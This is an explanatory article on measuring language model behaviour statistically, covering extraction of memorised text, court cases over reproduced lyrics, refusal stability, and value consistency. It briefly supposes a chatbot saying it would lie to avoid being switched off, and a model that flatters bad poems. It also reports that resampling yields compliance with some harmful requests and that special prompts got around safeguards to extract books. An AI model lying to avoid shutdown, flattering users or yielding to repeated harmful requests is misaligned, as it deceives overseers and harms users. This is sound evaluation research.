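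Greedy decoding can also overstate how much a user is likely to see. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing reached the greedy figure only after more than 17 samples. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more emails from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo whenever n and p were the same for both models.

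With enough samples, a model might by chance produce a passage it had never memorised. To check this, Hayes and colleagues repeated the calculation with 10,000 emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training. An email qualified if the model had at least a 90 per cent chance of reproducing it within 500,000 samples, which requires a probability of only about 5 in a million per sample. Of the unseen emails, 0.3 per cent qualified, compared with 4.4 per cent of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of text.

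### Books, near copies and diffusion models

One changed comma breaks an exact match, so Hayes and colleagues define a looser version that accepts any ending within a chosen distance of the original. In the Pythia 12B example, the greedy text differed from the original by 13.6 per cent, measured by the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. A test that allowed differences of up to 15 per cent would have counted it as a copy.

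*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) later applied the method to whole books, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, by moving a window through each book and using each stretch in turn as the target. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work found models had memorised some copyrighted books far more fully than researchers had thought, in some cases enough for a nearly complete reconstruction. It also cites later work by Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted large parts of copyrighted books almost word for word from commercial systems, although they needed special prompts to get around the safeguards.

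When testers move a window through a book, they give the model the original text before each passage. Suppose each of 100 consecutive passages has a probability of 0.9 given that text. The probability that one sample reproduces all 100 in a row is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. A model that can complete nearly any passage of the book therefore can't be relied on to recite the whole book from the beginning.

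Luo and colleagues extended (n, p)-extraction to diffusion language models, which start from a text with masked positions and fill in several at each step, in no fixed order. The researcher masks any part of a training passage and calculates the probability that the model restores it exactly. Because the filling order varies, the researcher must average this probability over several runs, whereas one pass is enough for a model that writes from left to right.

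The number of steps matters because tokens filled in at the same step can't depend on one another. Suppose two tokens of an email address are masked. The model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 while the other is missing, but gives the second 0.98 once the first is in place. The probability of restoring the address is 0.25 if both are filled at once and 0.49 if they are filled one after the other. Luo and colleagues prove that splitting steps into smaller ones never lowers the probability of an exact copy, provided the order stays fixed and additional correct tokens never make the remaining ones harder to restore. In their tests, diffusion models leaked less personal information than left-to-right models given the same prefixes. A claim about a diffusion model should therefore state the number of steps along with the other decoding settings.

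### Memorisation or coincidence in court

Courts have had to decide whether a model's output proves that the model contains a protected work. In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the official German text, the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers obtained altered versions of the lyrics without web search by asking simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were.

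GEMA argued that the chatbot returned the lyrics consistently, because the probabilities of memorised tokens were often close to 100 per cent and the random draw mainly changed the introductory and closing remarks. OpenAI replied that GEMA's own exhibits showed inconsistent outputs, and that GEMA had provoked these outputs by trying its prompts several times.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled out coincidence because of the complexity and length of the songs, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's summary. One of the judgment's headnotes says that comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt can establish memorisation. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced the lyrics are "reproducibly contained" in the models, but "reproducibly" seems to mean that someone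 can get the text out again, not that it comes out at any particular rate. An appeal went to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

A long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If a model had never seen a lyric of 100 tokens but still gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, which is generous, it would produce the whole lyric with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. No realistic number of attempts would make that likely. A single long match can therefore show that a model has memorised a text, while a correct answer to one yes-or-no question shows very little. The number of attempts matters a great deal for short matches. On the same assumption, a line of ten tokens would appear by chance about once in a thousand samples, so 176 attempts would have a 16 per cent chance of producing it.

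In a later case against the music generator Suno, GEMA's employees and lawyers repeated identical prompts for each of six songs, from 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" (LG München I, 2026). Each prompt produced two recordings, and GEMA submitted the one that showed the infringement most strikingly. It argued that other recordings also infringed and that this happened consistently. Suno objected that GEMA had needed 338 targeted attempts and had supplied the original lyrics, which constrained the rhythm and melody.

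The court again ruled mostly for GEMA. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* links the finding to outputs that reproduced the songs in response to relatively simple prompts. If only one of the 352 recordings made for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" had resembled the song, the observed rate would have been about 0.3 per cent. That one recording could still show that the model can reproduce the song, if the resemblance was too close to be chance and didn't come from the lyrics in the prompt. But it would be poor evidence for GEMA's further claim that the model does so consistently, which only a count of all the recordings could support.

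### How stable refusals are

A model that refuses a harmful request in most samples may still comply in some, and those are the replies that matter most. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label.

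| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because it covers 20 responses instead of five. If 2 per cent of the responses to a request differ from the rest, a set of five will include at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time, and a set of 20 about 33 per cent of the time. Shares of changed decisions are therefore comparable only between tests that sample the same number of responses per request.

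Larsen also measured how often a single response agreed with the majority label of all 20 responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, it agreed in 92.5 per cent of cases. At a fixed temperature, where the majority came from five responses, agreement was 98.7 per cent at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. A randomly chosen response matches the majority label as often as that label occurs, so the 92.5 per cent is the average share of the most common label.

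Ten responses raised the agreement to 97.8 per cent, and Larsen recommends ten when an evaluation mixes temperatures. Ten is reasonable for finding the majority label, but if a model refuses a request in 19 of 20 responses, the majority label is "refusal" even though the other response complies at least in part. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one response complied fully. Even 20 refusals in 20 independent samples are compatible with a compliance rate of up to 14 per cent.

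The grading rule changed the results considerably. On average, 24.9 per cent of requests received more than one of the three labels. The figure fell to 17.8 per cent when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4 per cent when Larsen counted it as refusal. The grader also sometimes gave identical responses different labels. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the grader gave mixed labels to nine of these sets.

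In an exploratory breakdown, requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, with the most common label covering only 57 per cent of responses on average. For the 15 requests about self-harm, it covered 99 per cent. Larsen suggests that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it less clear whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

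### What one transcript shows about character

People often describe a chatbot as kind, vain or hostile based on one striking conversation. Suppose somebody posts a transcript in which a chatbot says it would lie to avoid being switched off. If genuine, the transcript shows that the model can produce this reply after the preceding messages, which may have included a request to play a villain.

How a transcript was found matters as much as what it contains. If a reply has a probability of one in a million and people have ten million similar conversations, about ten of them will contain it, and people are likely to share those ten. Such a transcript would almost certainly appear online whether the reply's probability were one in a million or one in ten, so its appearance is almost no evidence of which is true. A tester who planned a single run and got the same reply would have better evidence,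 because nobody had picked that run out of millions.

A claim about a model's character is usually about what it does in a certain kind of situation, so the relevant rate is how often it behaves that way in those situations, rather than in all conversations. A model that praises 95 per cent of the bad poems it receives has a strong tendency to flatter, even if only one conversation in a thousand involves a poem. To measure that rate, a researcher needs many different poems and repeated samples for each one.

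Recent studies of models' values show why repetition alone isn't enough. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. One option reflected a secular or "emancipative" value, such as personal choice or equality, and the other the opposing value. Most models answered each scenario 30 times at temperature 0, and three answered 50 times. They nearly always chose the same option each time, with agreement rates from 91.7 to 100 per cent and a median of about 99.5 per cent.

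Agreement at temperature 0 doesn't show how probable an answer was, or that a model has the same values in every situation. Averaged over all the models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 57 per cent when the model acted as an agent and 80 per cent when it judged someone else's behaviour. The scenarios differed between these roles, which may explain part of the gap. Some models changed much more than others. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose the second option, usually the secular or emancipative one, in 35 per cent of its answers as an agent and 68 per cent as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it in 79 and 88 per cent.

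The order of the options could also produce consistent answers that don't reflect values. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, and the order stayed fixed in the main test. A model that preferred the second option would therefore have looked strongly secular and emancipative in every run. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial effect of order in a pilot study, but they did not record the pilot's size or details. They plan to repeat the test with both orders.

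Comparisons between models were more stable than the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in all four roles on both value scales, although some mid-ranked models moved 9 to 14 places. The claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more emancipative than most of the other models tested is therefore better supported than any particular percentage for it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, treated a model's values as a distribution instead of a single score. They put 150,000 queries covering 625 scenarios to each of 106 models and compared the results with surveys of about 95,000 people. Most models were further from every country's average than any two countries were from each other. In about half of 21 representative models, answers also varied less than they did within any national group. This is consistent with a model's answers varying around a stable centre,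 though variation between one model's repeated answers isn't the same as variation between people.

Zhang and colleagues also found much less agreement when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged to a social media post. More than half of the queries received inconsistent answers over five runs at temperature 0.2. The task has a reference answer and concerns taste more than values, so the result doesn't contradict the high agreement in *GYROval*. But it shows that an agreement rate means little without the task, the number of possible answers and the temperature. Two random choices agree half the time when there are two options, but only 5 per cent of the time when there are 20.

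### What to report

A report should give the number of samples, the grading rule, and the observed rate with an interval, as well as the model, prompt, decoding method, property and threshold. The table lists the evidence each kind of claim needs and the details that most often change the result.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Details that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| The model tends to say F | A lower limit above 0.5 | Whether refusals count in the total |
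| Users can rely on the model for F | A lower limit above the threshold set by the cost of a mistake | The product's own settings and a range of ordinary wordings |
| The model can reproduce a text | One match too long and close to be chance | All attempts, including failures, and how much of the original the prompt contained |
| The model does not produce F | An upper limit low enough for the expected number of requests | The number of samples and the treatment of partial cases |
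| The model has a character trait | A high rate across many situations in which the trait would show | How the researcher chose the situations, and the rate in each |

The interval also needs a label stating which sources of uncertainty it covers, because it may cover only one. Didenko and colleagues distinguish variation between runs, variation between questions, and variation caused by the prompt or scoring method. Their 30 runs per scenario produced 6,750 answers for a typical model, but the runs were so similar that these answers provided only about as much information as 227 independent ones.

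A complete report on a model's answers about the capital of Australia might state that a named model version received only the question, in 300 separate conversations at temperature 1 without truncation. Replies counted as correct if they settled on Canberra, and 291 did, a rate of 97 per cent with a 95 per cent interval from 94 to 98 per cent. This result supports a claim of robustness at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.95, and only for that wording of the question.

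A claim that a model leaks private text could rest on a much lower probability. If an exact copy of a private letter appeared in 3 of 2,000 samples, the rate would be 0.15 per cent, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.44 per cent. At those rates, a million requests with the same prompt and settings would produce about 300 to 4,400 copies.
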